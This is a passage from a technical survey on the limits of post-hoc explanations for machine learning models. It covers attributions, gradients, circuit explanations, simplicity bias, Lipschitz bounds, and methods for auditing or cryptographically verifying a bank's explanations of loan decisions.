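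Their own algorithm only needs to query f, and works when the features are independent and each takes a limited number of values. It rewrites f as a sum of terms that each depend on a particular set of features. The squared weights of these terms add up to 1, so only a few can be large. The algorithm searches for the large ones feature by feature and abandons any branch with little total weight. With high probability, it returns a set of at most k features whose average agreement is within ε of the best possible. In experiments on neural networks, it found the best set more often than a greedy method, particularly for larger k.

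The running time grows polynomially with the number of features, but it also depends on (ck/ε)^k, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take. For yes-no features and ε = 0.1, this quantity is 216,000 when k = 3 and 10 billion when k = 5. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological research that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables, so the running time gets very long at around the size where explanations stop being readable.

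Global explanations are easier to compute, but that is little help to a refused applicant. In the example with two yes-no features, knowing one of them predicts the decision 82% of the time on average, but only 10% of the time for the person with two yeses. The hardness results concern the worst model in a class, so they don't establish how hard it is to explain a particular model. They also don't apply to explanations that aren't guaranteed to be minimal, such as gradients, which take little compute even for a very large network.

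### Complex models and models with many features

A linear model with 1,000 features has a short and exact explanation, its weights. Without noise, 1,001 queries are enough to find them, one with every feature at its baseline and one with each feature switched on in turn. The smallest sufficient reason for a yes-or-no decision is also easy to compute. An algorithm can rank the features by how far their worst possible values could push the score against the current decision, then fix them from the top until the rest can no longer reverse it. For a linear model, then, having many features increases the number of queries but doesn't make the explanation wrong or hard to compute.

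Even a function of a single feature can have arbitrarily high Kolmogorov complexity, and it can bend so often that every linear explanation fails a short distance from x0. The complexity gap and the width of the linear neighbourhood therefore depend on the complexity of f, and one feature is enough to make the gap large and the neighbourhood narrow.

The number of queries depends mainly on the number of features. If ten features matter, going from 1,000 candidates to 2,000 adds only about 10 bits to the message, but if the explanation gives a number to every feature, the same change doubles the message's length. A more complex model can require even more queries when its interactions act as noise in a linear method.

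Both factors affect how long an accurate explanation must be. In Rao's (L/δ)^d, the steepness of f sets the base and the number of features sets the exponent. Both factors also affect how hard an explanation is to compute. Thirty features have about a billion subsets, and the type of model determines whether an algorithm can avoid searching through them.

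## Whether large trained networks meet the theorems' assumptions

The impossibility theorems apply to sets of functions that mathematicians chose. A bank's neural network may belong to such a set, but a receiver who knows it was trained on real data can rule out some of the other members. Four assumptions need checking against real networks: that the function class is rich, that its members may bend arbitrarily sharply, that a method must succeed on all of them, and that inputs are continuous. The theorems may not cover the new kinds of explanation that come with language models.

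### Which counterexamples training can produce

Neural networks can represent the counterexamples in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem on complete attributions, because a large enough ReLU network can compute any continuous piecewise linear function exactly. But Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the training data or the learning algorithm might add structure that makes attributions more reliable than the theorem suggests.

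Real models are also finite. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative for trees of depth at most K if the sample used to measure complexity is large enough. They prove the second result using at least 2^K sample points, which is over a billion for K = 30. A fixed network has a similar limit because it cannot fit random labels on arbitrarily many points, so proofs for unlimited classes do not literally apply to it. This is a weak reason to dismiss the theorems for real networks, because a limit that only matters at a billion sample points leaves room for very different functions.

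A better reason to doubt the assumption is that networks are biased towards simple functions, as *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) proposed. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this on networks with seven yes-no features. Such a network has 128 possible inputs, so it could compute any of 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, functions. They drew the weights at random 100 million times and measured each function's complexity by how well the list of its 128 outputs compresses. The probability of a function fell exponentially with its complexity. Because the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, the two effects roughly cancelled, and the network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If every function were equally likely,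 almost every draw would be complex.

They then weakened this bias by drawing larger starting weights, and trained both versions of the network on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made errors on them. The strongly biased network usually found a function simpler than the true one. The weakly biased network usually found a more complex one, and did much worse on the other 64 inputs when the true function was simple.

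*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) summarises similar evidence for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Transformers learn simple functions first and have trouble with functions that are very sensitive to their inputs. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), this bias towards simple functions is so strong that researchers can construct noisy data from which transformers fail to learn. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found that the bias also depends on design choices, particularly the activation function.

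Linear regions provide a second measure of complexity. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, counted the regions of the input space in which each unit of a ReLU network stays either on or off, so that the network is linear there. The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth. But for N units and a smaller number d of input features, Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number per unit of volume is at most

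(cN)^d / d!

where c is a constant. The proof requires limits on the network's slopes and on how tightly its biases cluster, which hold at the start of training but might not hold later.

They therefore also counted regions during training. For a network with three layers of 32 units, the formula with c = 1 gives 96 regions along a line and 96²/2 = 4,608 in a plane. They trained such networks on handwritten digits, on digits with partly random labels, and on random points in a plane. The counts stayed within a small factor of the prediction, even though memorising random labels should favour networks with more regions. They argue that a unit creates many regions only if its input crosses the unit's threshold many times, which takes steep slopes or precise coordination between units. Gradient-based training seems to have trouble finding either. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU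 Transition Graph* (2025) estimates about 7,000 regions for networks with four layers of 128 units, compared with an upper bound of 4 × 10^15, although such estimates can miss small regions.

A network can have far fewer linear regions than the maximum and still have a great many. For N = 10,000 units and a digit image of d = 784 pixels, N^d/d! is about 10^1205. Along a line, the number of regions is close to the number of units, so a network with a million units would have about a million linear pieces there. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) finds that, before training, the average distance to the nearest region boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A gradient is exact only up to that boundary. Beyond it, the gradient's accuracy depends on how much the slope changes from one region to the next, which a count of regions does not measure. *On the Local Complexity of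 Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) connects the density of regions to how much the function varies, but leaves open how training changes that density.

None of this rules out the functions in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof, because those functions are simple. The function g, which has the same attribution as f(x) = x but is decreasing at x0, needs only two hidden units. A network trained on data that follow g could easily learn it, and someone without those data has no reason to exclude it. The experiments on small trained networks, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance, are consistent with this conclusion.

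Trained networks are less likely to meet the assumptions of the proof that gradients are uninformative. Networks can memorise random labels, as the proof requires, but they would also need a tiny bend at x0 that does not affect the nearest sample point. Four ReLU units can add such a bend at x0 = 0, with slope c between −w and w, slope −c from −2w to −w and from w to 2w, and no effect beyond that. But if no training example lies inside the bend, nothing in the data would lead training to place four thresholds there.

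### How steep and how curved networks are

A receiver who can rule out such bends learns something from a gradient. Günther and colleagues first tried to rule them out by limiting the slope, but the bend above never adds a slope steeper than c, however narrow it is. They prove that gradients become informative if there is also a limit β on how fast the slope changes. For weak counterfactuals, a limit on the slope is enough if the receiver also learns the score at the counterfactual, because inputs close to the counterfactual must then share its label. A limit on the slope alone does not make complete attributions more informative, since Bilodeau and colleagues note that their counterexamples can satisfy such a limit.

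A network with finite weights and smooth activation functions has finite slope and curvature on any closed, bounded set of inputs, so its gradients are technically informative if the receiver knows some limits on that slope and curvature. But very large limits are almost useless, as in the earlier example with β = 100. A ReLU network has no finite β, because its slope jumps.

The guaranteed limits on how sharply a transformer's output can change with its input are very large. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) notes that self-attention, the operation with which a transformer combines information from different parts of a text, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. If the inputs are bounded, it has one that grows with the square root of the text's length, according to *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026). *Softmax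 is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the softmax function inside self-attention has a limit of only 1/2, and reports measured values up to 0.4999 in the language model GPT-2. Depth makes the guaranteed limit for a whole network large, because the limits of successive layers multiply. A layer that adds its result to its input has a limit of 1 + L, where L is the limit for the added part. With 64 such layers and L = 1, the limit for the whole network is 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19.

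In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) enforced a Lipschitz bound, an upper limit on how steeply a model's output can change, during training. Their 145-million-parameter transformer with a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264. They calculated this bound by combining the bounds of the model's parts, so the actual slopes may be far smaller. On one large batch of text, the largest value inside this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, which suggests that it operates far from the worst case. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still calls limiting the Lipschitz constant of transformers an open problem.

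In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) measured slopes directly in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They slightly changed the model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, and recorded the change in its last hidden layer. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the slope was 615 in the steepest direction, 387 in the second steepest and about 3 × 10^−9 in the flattest. These slopes come from a different model and use a different scale from Newhouse and colleagues' guaranteed limits, but the gap is so large that the limits are probably a poor guide to real slopes.

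Because computers store numbers with limited precision, most of the tiniest changes to the input had no effect on the last hidden layer, while a few caused a sudden jump. Dividing such a jump by the size of the step gave apparent slopes above a million, which were similar in all directions. With a step of 0.1, the response again varied with direction roughly as the true slopes predict. Estimating a gradient by changing the input therefore requires a step large enough to avoid rounding effects but small enough to remain local. Strictly, the program on the computer is a step function, like a decision tree with an enormous number of leaves, so it can be called smooth only at a coarser scale.

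On ordinary prompts, these jumps hardly changed how far the model's first choice led its second. Islam and colleagues then moved an input to a near-tie between two continuations and tested a grid of points around it, spaced 10^−10 apart. About 16% of neighbouring points differed in which continuation the model preferred. Near such a tie, an explanation of that preference would be close to arbitrary. Small differences can also grow as a model generates a long text, and *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of chaos in this process. An explanation of a whole answer may therefore be less stable than an explanation of its first word.

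All these measurements are of slope, but how far a gradient explanation holds depends on curvature. If the gradient has length s and changes by at most β per unit of distance, moving in its direction is guaranteed to keep raising the output only up to a distance of s/β.

Image classifiers provide the best evidence that a model can be accurate without being rough. Günther and colleagues cite work by Srinivas and colleagues and by Serrurier's group, who built accurate classifiers with low curvature. Serrurier's group trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and argued that these are also easier to explain. Other researchers have found that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers often look like noise, while those of classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations often make sense to people. Newhouse and colleagues compared two networks that each classified 45% of small colour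 photographs correctly. The network with a Lipschitz constant guaranteed to be at most 15.2 stayed accurate under larger deliberate perturbations than the one with a limit of 7,618.8.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not by itself restrict a classifier's labels, however, because dividing any classifier's score by its Lipschitz constant produces a function with constant 1 and the same labels. The slope matters only relative to the score. If the constant is 1 and an applicant's score is −0.3, nobody within a distance of 0.3 can have a positive score. The division reduces β and s by the same factor, so the distance s/β stays the same. A developer who wants to offer smoothness as a guarantee should therefore report such distances. The transformers that Newhouse and colleagues trained lost almost half of their accuracy when the slope was limited this tightly.

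### What a gradient reveals in a typical case

Even without a guaranteed limit, a receiver may have good reason to think that sharp bends are improbable. A *Gaussian process* makes this idea precise. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs follow a joint bell curve. Suppose that each output has mean 0 and variance 1, and that outputs at two inputs a distance r apart have the correlation

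exp(−r² / 2l²)

This formula is called the *squared-exponential kernel*. The length l sets how far one must move before the output becomes largely unpredictable.

A receiver who knows only f(x0) is left with a variance of 1 − exp(−r²/l²) at distance r. The slope at x0 has variance 1/l², is independent of f(x0), and has a covariance of (r/l²) exp(−r²/2l²) with the output at distance r. Learning the slope removes the square of this covariance divided by the slope's variance, which leaves

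1 − (1 + r²/l²) · exp(−r²/l²)

At distance l, the gradient reduces the variance from 0.63 to 0.26. At distance 2l, it reduces it only from 0.98 to 0.91.

The same gradient is uninformative by Günther and colleagues' definition. Suppose we squeeze the outputs into the range from −1 to 1 to make the complexity finite. Very wiggly functions are improbable under the Gaussian process but not impossible, so the remaining candidates can still fit any labels on a random sample, and the complexity stays at 1. A receiver with a sound prior can therefore learn a great deal about nearby inputs from an explanation that is useless in the worst case.

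The formulas hold for any number of features, but typical distances grow with the number of features. If ten independent features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two random inputs are about 1.3 apart. With l = 1, knowing the gradient reduces the variance at that distance from 0.81 to 0.50. With 1,000 features, the typical distance is about 13, and the gradient at one input gives practically no information about the function's value at another random input. The gradient can be informative at greater distances if the function hardly depends on most of the features.

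The prior also has to be right. Suppose the receiver assumes l = 1, but the true length is 0.25. The receiver then expects a squared error of 0.26 when predicting the output at a distance of 1. The actual average is about 7.2, because the slopes are much steeper than the receiver assumed and carry almost no information about outputs that far away. Always predicting 0, without using the explanation or f(x0), would give an average squared error of only 1. The simplicity bias of neural networks is a reason to expect some smoothness, but it is not enough to determine l for a particular bank's model.

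Attributions can also be informative in this setting. With one feature and a single baseline input, a complete attribution reveals the output at the baseline. If the baseline is below x0 and its output is lower than the receiver expected, the function is probably rising at x0. This guess is right 78% of the time when the baseline is at distance l from x0, 59% at 2l and 51% at 3l. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem therefore describes the typical case well when the baseline is far away, but understates how informative the attribution is when the baseline is close.

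They also give an average-case result for functions of the form ax^n − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x0 = 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases if x^n averages between 1/2 and 1 on the baseline. The result as printed needs a further condition, such as x averaging zero on the baseline. Under that condition, with n = 2 and an average x² of 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time. The attribution therefore has the same sign as the slope 70% of the time, but always answering "falling" would be right 69% of the time. However, someone who knows this family of functions can use the attribution to solve for a and get the slope exactly.

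### When the input is text

Language models take sequences of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, measured how strongly the outputs of GPT-2, Gemma-2B and RoBERTa depend on each of 256 tokens, using the average size of the slope. Between five and ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence (ten is the most that could), so together they had at least half of it. This supports short explanations that list only the most important tokens, but every token had some influence, so a short list always leaves some of it out.

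The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential. An attribution that ranks the first word highest may therefore be correct about the model but still mislead a reader who thinks the word's content decided the answer.

Discrete inputs also change what the definition of informativeness implies. Its negative results for continuous data depend on a random sample almost never including a particular input. With N equally likely texts, one sample point and the class of all functions with values between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1 − 1/N once the receiver knows the prediction. Learning the output for any other text lowers it to 1 − 2/N, so every additional answer from the model counts as informative. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 texts of ten tokens, so each answer lowers the complexity by only about 10^−47.

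Gradients do not benefit even this much, because texts correspond to isolated points in the embedding space. A differentiable function can have any slope at one of these points and any value at the others, so the gradient helps predict the effect of replacing a word only if the function is nearly linear between the two embeddings.

SHAP usually treats each token as present or absent, so a text of 20 tokens has 2^20, or about a million, versions. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid, if the number of sample points is at least the number of cells minus one. For the 20-token text, that is about a million points. The result also assumes that data can fall into every cell, but sentences with arbitrary words missing rarely occur in practice. In a counterexample with two features that are always equal, SHAP is uninformative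 because how it divides credit between them depends on the outputs for combinations that never occur. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the theorem on guessing to extend to discrete features with more than a few values.

### Explanations in words and explanations of circuits

A user can also ask a language model to explain its own answer. Suppose a bank's language model refuses a loan and, when asked why, says the debt was too high. This explanation is the model's output for a second input, which consists of the application, the refusal and the question. Under the definition of informativeness, it counts the same as any other extra query, regardless of what its words mean.

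The model's written explanation is evidence about the refusal only if the receiver can assume a link between what the model writes and how it decides. Suppose the model relies on either debt or postcode, with equal probability, and gives one of them as its reason. If the stated reason is correct 80% of the time in both cases, a receiver who reads "debt" should be 80% confident that the model relied on debt. If the model writes "debt" regardless of what it relied on, perhaps because people usually give that reason in similar texts, the receiver's confidence should stay at 50%. The explanation is then as trivial as one the bank invents without looking at the model.

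No analysis of the sentence alone can distinguish these cases. A tester could change the debt and the postcode separately and check whether the stated reason matches the feature that changes the decision. A tester could also train several models that rely on different features and compare their explanations for the same applicant. If the explanations all contain the same reason, they do not distinguish between the models. A high success rate in either test would be evidence only about similar questions and models.

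A *circuit* explanation describes which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of research outside the scope of their paper. Their definition treats an explanation as computed from the function f, and two networks can compute the same function with different parts. One could extend the definition by letting the receiver consider a set of networks instead of a set of functions. A circuit explanation would then be informative if the networks that contain the circuit compute a less complex set of functions than the networks the receiver considered before the explanation.

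This extension would not make circuit explanations unique. Take a network with one yes-no input x, coded as 0 or 1, and two hidden units that both copy it. The output is

min(1, h1 + h2)

which equals x. If we remove the second unit, the first alone still gives the correct output for both inputs. If we remove the first unit instead, the second alone does so too. "The first unit computes the answer" and "the second unit computes the answer" therefore pass the same test, although they name entirely different parts. A test that asks which single unit the network cannot do without would find neither.

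A circuit can also have more than one interpretation. Suppose a unit switches on when two features are both present, and the features always appear together in the data. "The unit detects both features" and "the unit detects at least one of them" then fit every observation. Only unusual inputs, with one feature but not the other, can distinguish the two descriptions. Someone with access to a network's internals can therefore know exactly what it computes without knowing which short description of the computation is right.

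### Which assumptions hold

The verdicts differ by method and by receiver:

| Assumption | Do large trained networks meet it? |
|---|---|
| The class contains the counterexamples | Yes for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, because the counterexamples are simple functions that training can produce. Doubtful for gradients, because training has little reason to create tiny bends at x0. |
| Slope and curvature have no limit | Not strictly, if activations are smooth and inputs bounded. But the guaranteed limits for accurate transformers are too large to be useful. Some image classifiers have useful limits by design. |
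| The method must succeed on every function | A reasonable demand if the receiver distrusts the provider or does not know how quickly f varies. Too strict for a developer who has measured this. |
| Inputs are continuous | Not for text. Discrete inputs make extra answers formally informative, but by a negligible amount, and they do not rescue gradients. |
| The explanation depends only on f | Yes for attributions. A model's own words also qualify, but only as one more output. Circuit explanations do not, and need a different definition. |

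## Checking explanations from outside when the provider is not trusted

Günther and colleagues point out that even an honest provider's explanations can be uninformative. A refused loan applicant may also face a bank that doesn't want them to learn the real reason. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call this an adversarial situation. The applicant wants grounds for contesting the refusal, while the bank wants an explanation that nobody can contest. The bank also trains the model, chooses the explanation method and sets its parameters.

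The provider may not even need to lie. For example, it can reverse the sign of an attribution by choosing a different baseline, as happened with the refused applicant's income. Bordt and colleagues argue that local explanations leave so much room for choice that a provider can pick a convenient one without anyone noticing.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer et al., 2025) lists cruder methods. A provider can explain a different model from the one that makes the decisions, swap models for particular applicants, or change the model after an audit. The paper also cites several studies in which researchers manipulated explanations in realistic settings with a feasible amount of computing. Less evidence exists about deployed systems. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) cites a study of Facebook's explanations for why users see particular ads, which found that they are "incomplete and can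 be misleading". Incomplete explanations would make deliberate manipulation easier to hide, but the finding doesn't prove that any took place.

### Why one applicant cannot catch a lie

Le Merrer and Trédan compare the provider to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them another reason. They prove that a single explanation cannot expose this. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant for being foreign. It can then invent a rule that ignores nationality but still refuses this applicant, such as "refuse anyone with an income of at most 2,500 and a debt of at least 18,000". The bank explains this rule instead of the one it used. The applicant can confirm that they fit the description and that the bank refused them, so the explanation seems correct.

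The lie is exposed only if someone else who fits the description gets a loan. Le Merrer and Trédan find that even an observer who collects several explanations is unlikely to encounter such a contradiction in practice.

### What the auditor measures

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg calculate how much data an auditor, or a group of applicants who pool their decisions and explanations, would need to check the explanations. They treat an explanation of the decision f(x) as a pair (R_x, g_x), where R_x is a region around x and g_x is a simple rule that should reproduce the decisions of f in that region. For an anchor, the region is a box and the rule gives everyone in it the same label. For a gradient explanation, they take the region to be a ball around x and the rule to be linear.

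The *local loss* is the share of people in the region for whom the rule is wrong:

L(x) = P( g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R_x )

If a box is supposed to contain only refused applicants but 3% of them got a loan, the local loss is 0.03. The auditor chooses a threshold γ above which an explanation counts as bad. The *explainability loss* is then the share of people who get a bad explanation:

L_γ = P( L(x) ≥ γ )

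Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this to the average local loss, which can be the same whether explanations are terrible for a few people or mediocre for many.

The *locality* λ is the smallest share of the data that any explanation's region contains. A provider can always reduce the local loss to zero by shrinking each region until it contains only the applicant, but such an explanation only repeats the decision.

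The auditor receives data on n randomly drawn people, including the decision and explanation each person was given, and cannot ask about anyone else. The auditor must estimate the explainability loss to within ε2, but may count an explanation as above or below the threshold if its local loss is within a fraction ε1 of the threshold.

### Why the auditor needs several people from the same region

Suppose the bank sorts applicants into a million boxes, each with the same share of the population, and tells everyone that all people in their box get the same decision as they do. The auditor sets γ at 15%. Consider two models that the bank might be using:

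- In every box, 10% of people get a loan. The explanation is acceptable for the 90% whom the bank refuses and bad for the other 10%, so the explainability loss is 10%.
- Half of the boxes contain only refusals, and in the other half 20% of people get a loan. Everyone in a mixed box has a bad explanation, so the explainability loss is 50%.

Under both models, 10% of all applicants get a loan, so an auditor who sees only one person from each box cannot tell the models apart. Two people from the same box get different decisions 18% of the time under the first model and 16% under the second, so the auditor needs many such pairs to distinguish the models.

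The proof by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg uses more elaborate patterns of this kind. With ε1 and ε2 both at 1%, their construction gives two kinds of model with explainability losses of 50% and about 54%. No auditor can distinguish them until at least 24 people in the sample fall into the same region.

Their theorem states that for every auditor and almost any continuous data distribution, there are a model and a set of box explanations with locality λ for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if n is at most

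c0 / (ε · λ^(1 − c1·ε))

Here ε is the larger of ε1 and ε2, and c0 and c1 are constants. When ε is small, the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. The proof assumes that λ is less than ε2², so if ε2 is 1%, λ must be less than one in 10,000.

They also describe an auditor that succeeds with a sample of about

1/ε2² + 1/(λγ²ε1²)

people, ignoring logarithmic factors. This auditor divides the sample into two parts and uses the people in one part to check the explanations given to the other. The first term is the number of explanations to check, and the second ensures that enough people fall into each region. For example, an auditor who wants to see 100 people from a region that covers one in a million needs about 100 million decisions.

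Catching a false explanation can take much less data than measuring the explainability loss. In the million-box example, suppose the bank has made up its explanations and half of the people in each box get a loan. A sample of 2,000 people contains about two million pairs. About two of these pairs share a box, and on average one of them has received different decisions. One such pair is enough to disprove the claim that everyone in the box is treated alike. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's warning that users cannot tell whether explanations are "completely made-up" is therefore too strong when λ is one in a million and the bank claims that there are no exceptions. If the bank claims only that most people in the box get the same decision, one such pair is weak evidence against the claim.

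Locality is also a crude measure, because one tiny region makes λ tiny even if all the others are large. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, give a finer analysis that applies to anchors. They find that the amount of data needed to estimate the average decision in each person's region grows roughly in proportion to the sum of two numbers. Both numbers describe groups of people in which nobody lies in anyone else's region. The first is the size of the largest such group whose decisions could follow any pattern, as far as the auditor knows. The second is the size of the largest such group in which each person's region contains someone with the opposite decision.

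Many small, separate regions can make these numbers very large, which supports Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's conclusion. Bressan and colleagues also prove that an auditor who knows f completely may still need a large sample. The share of exceptions in a region depends on how many people of each kind there are, and the auditor can't learn that from the model alone.

### The three spheres

To show how small regions can get, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with d features. The data are split equally among three concentric spheres. The middle sphere has radius 1, and the other two are slightly smaller and slightly larger. The model accepts everyone on the inner and outer spheres and rejects everyone on the middle one. The provider has to explain a decision on the outer sphere with a linear rule that applies inside some ball.

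They prove that every such explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. With 10 features, that limit is about 5 in 100,000, and with 20 it is less than one in a billion. With 100 features, even the shortcut of looking for a single contradictory pair would take about 10^24 people.

The reason is that the spheres curve and the boundary of a linear rule is flat. Match each point on the middle sphere with the point directly above it on the outer sphere. The two have different labels, so a linear rule can be right about both only if its boundary passes between them. The gap between the spheres is so narrow that, in a region of any substantial size, the boundary passes between very few of these pairs. The rule is wrong about one point in each of the other pairs. (One step of the printed proof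 uses an inequality in the wrong direction, but the proof can be repaired and the result stands.)

The proof requires at least five features and spheres that almost touch. With 10 features, the outer sphere's radius exceeds the middle one's by less than three millionths. Even with a much wider gap, such as an outer radius of 1.1, a linear explanation without errors could cover only about one in 19,000 of the points on the outer sphere. A different kind of rule, "reject if the distance from the centre is close to 1", would help much more because it is short, correct and valid for all the data, however many features there are.

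Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect the locality of explanations to be extremely small for images, though they did not measure it in practice. For example, a map of the important pixels in one photograph is unlikely to help classify other photographs. They consider anchors useful and auditable for tabular data with few features.

Providers also have an innocent reason to choose small regions. In experiments in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), linear explanations became more accurate as they became more local on every dataset except COMPAS, which concerns criminal reoffending. On a census dataset, the paper's worst-case guarantee for computing an explanation required about 10^11 samples, but about 1,000 were enough in practice. An audit of real explanations may also need less data than the worst case suggests, though even some simple models are hard to audit, as the example of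 the three spheres shows.

### What passing the audit would prove

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg acknowledge that SHAP does not fit their framework, because it provides neither a region nor a rule. If the bank says that income contributed −2.5 and debt −1.5, no other applicant's decision can contradict those numbers. If the bank also reveals its scores, an auditor can check that the attribution is complete, but cannot check how the bank divided the total between income and debt.

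Gradient and LIME explanations can be checked from outside only if someone specifies the region where each explanation is supposed to hold. If a bank has not specified this region in advance, it can dismiss any counterexample as outside it.

Even a perfect audit result would not prove that an explanation is honest. Suppose that, within some region, all foreign applicants live in one district and all other applicants live elsewhere. A bank that refuses foreigners can then cite their district as the reason. The local loss is zero because the real and stated rules agree on everyone in the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore call a successful audit a necessary but not sufficient condition for trust. Bordt and colleagues add that in typical cases it is better to test the decisions directly, which makes the explanations redundant.

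### Letting the auditor choose the inputs

If the auditor can submit invented applications, the check no longer depends on how local the explanations are. Suppose the bank claims that a rule holds within a box, and the auditor submits 459 applications drawn at random from that box. If the rule were wrong in more than 1% of the box, the chance of finding no error would be less than 0.99^459, which is just under 1%. So if the auditor finds no error, it can be 99% confident that the rule is right in at least 99% of the box, however many features there are and however few people the box contains.

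*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) uses the same 99% standards to find a box of inputs within which an explanation holds. If the explanation wrongly describes a feature as unimportant, the box will be narrow along that feature, which exposes the error. Finding the largest box is computationally intractable.

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, set a stricter standard by requiring the explanation to be accurate enough at every point in the box. Their method searches for the worst point, then enlarges the box if that point passes and shrinks it if it fails. Random queries can easily miss a small pocket of errors. With 10 features, a pocket a tenth as wide as the box in every direction fills only one ten-billionth of it. One version of the method therefore concentrates queries around the points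 where the explanation fits worst, which helps if the fit worsens gradually toward the pocket.

Both approaches test the box by volume, whereas the local loss is measured over real people. If most applicants in a box fall in 1% of its volume, a rule can be right in the other 99% and still be wrong for most applicants. An auditor who knows how applicants are distributed can correct for this by drawing realistic applications. A hostile bank is a harder problem, because it might recognise test applications and answer them with a different model.

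### Proving that the bank ran the stated method

Cryptography can prevent the bank from switching models. In Yadav and colleagues' system, the bank first publishes a *commitment*, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each decision, it then provides a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the applicant verify, without seeing the weights, that the committed model produced the decision and that the bank ran LIME correctly on that model.

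LIME uses random points, so a dishonest bank could redraw them until it got a convenient explanation. To prevent this, the bank commits to one random number in advance, the applicant supplies another, and the two together determine the points. The bank then proves that the model's outputs at these points are correct and that the fitted linear rule is close to the best possible. Checking the finished rule takes less computation than proving each step of the fitting.

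Yadav and colleagues tested the system on datasets with 14 to 23 features, using neural networks with two layers of 16 hidden units and 300 LIME samples per explanation. A proof took at most about a minute and a half to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. The applicant therefore needs neither a large sample nor much computing power.

Proofs take much longer for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems need hundreds of seconds to prove one output of a model with billions of parameters. At 200 seconds per output, proving the 459 answers in the box test would take more than 25 hours. The paper's own scheme replaces the full proof with a check based on sampling. This reduces the time to milliseconds but relies on statistical properties of neural networks. The paper also describes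 a protocol for two competing servers that identifies the correct output when the servers disagree.

A different approach is to check the quality of the explanation itself. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) studies scores for how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, and gives a protocol for checking how close they are to the best possible scores. Suppose a company pays people for their data according to these scores and halves all the scores to save money. Someone who only measures the halved scores' prediction error, 0.22, may accept them without knowing that the best scores have an error of 0.022. To run the protocol, the checker has to retrain the model several times, and the number of retrainings depends on the required accuracy but not on the number of training examples.

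The mathematics applies to any linear attribution over items that are either present or absent, so in principle it could also cover features that an auditor switches on and off. But the checker needs correct outputs from the model, and a hostile bank might not supply them without a commitment and proofs.

None of these proofs limits which model the bank may commit to. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could train a model both to make biased decisions and to yield harmless explanations. LIME would then conceal the bias even when run exactly as promised, and every proof would still be valid. To rule this out, the bank would also have to prove how it trained the model. Cryptographers have developed proofs of training, but the system does not include one.

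## What an audit can still establish

An auditor can test whether a model reacts to a feature by changing that feature and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this over complete attributions and prove how many runs it takes. The method only works with a precise question. In one of their examples, researchers studying cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria "had no effect on the hazard ratio", a measure of the patients' risk of dying. They could have tested this directly by dropping each criterion and recalculating the ratio. If the refused loan applicant asks whether a debt of 5,000 euros would have been low enough, an auditor can find out with one query. The score would have been 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, so the bank would have granted the loan.

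### How many queries a precise question takes

It takes more queries to find out whether the output changes anywhere within a range. Suppose the auditor wants to tell apart two kinds of model. In one, the output stays exactly the same while a feature rises by up to δ. In the other, it changes by at least ε somewhere in that range. The auditor also knows that f has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. They try n random values from the range and conclude that the model reacts if any output differs from f(x0). This test never raises a false alarm, so its specificity is 1. Bilodeau and colleagues give its sensitivity as

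1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

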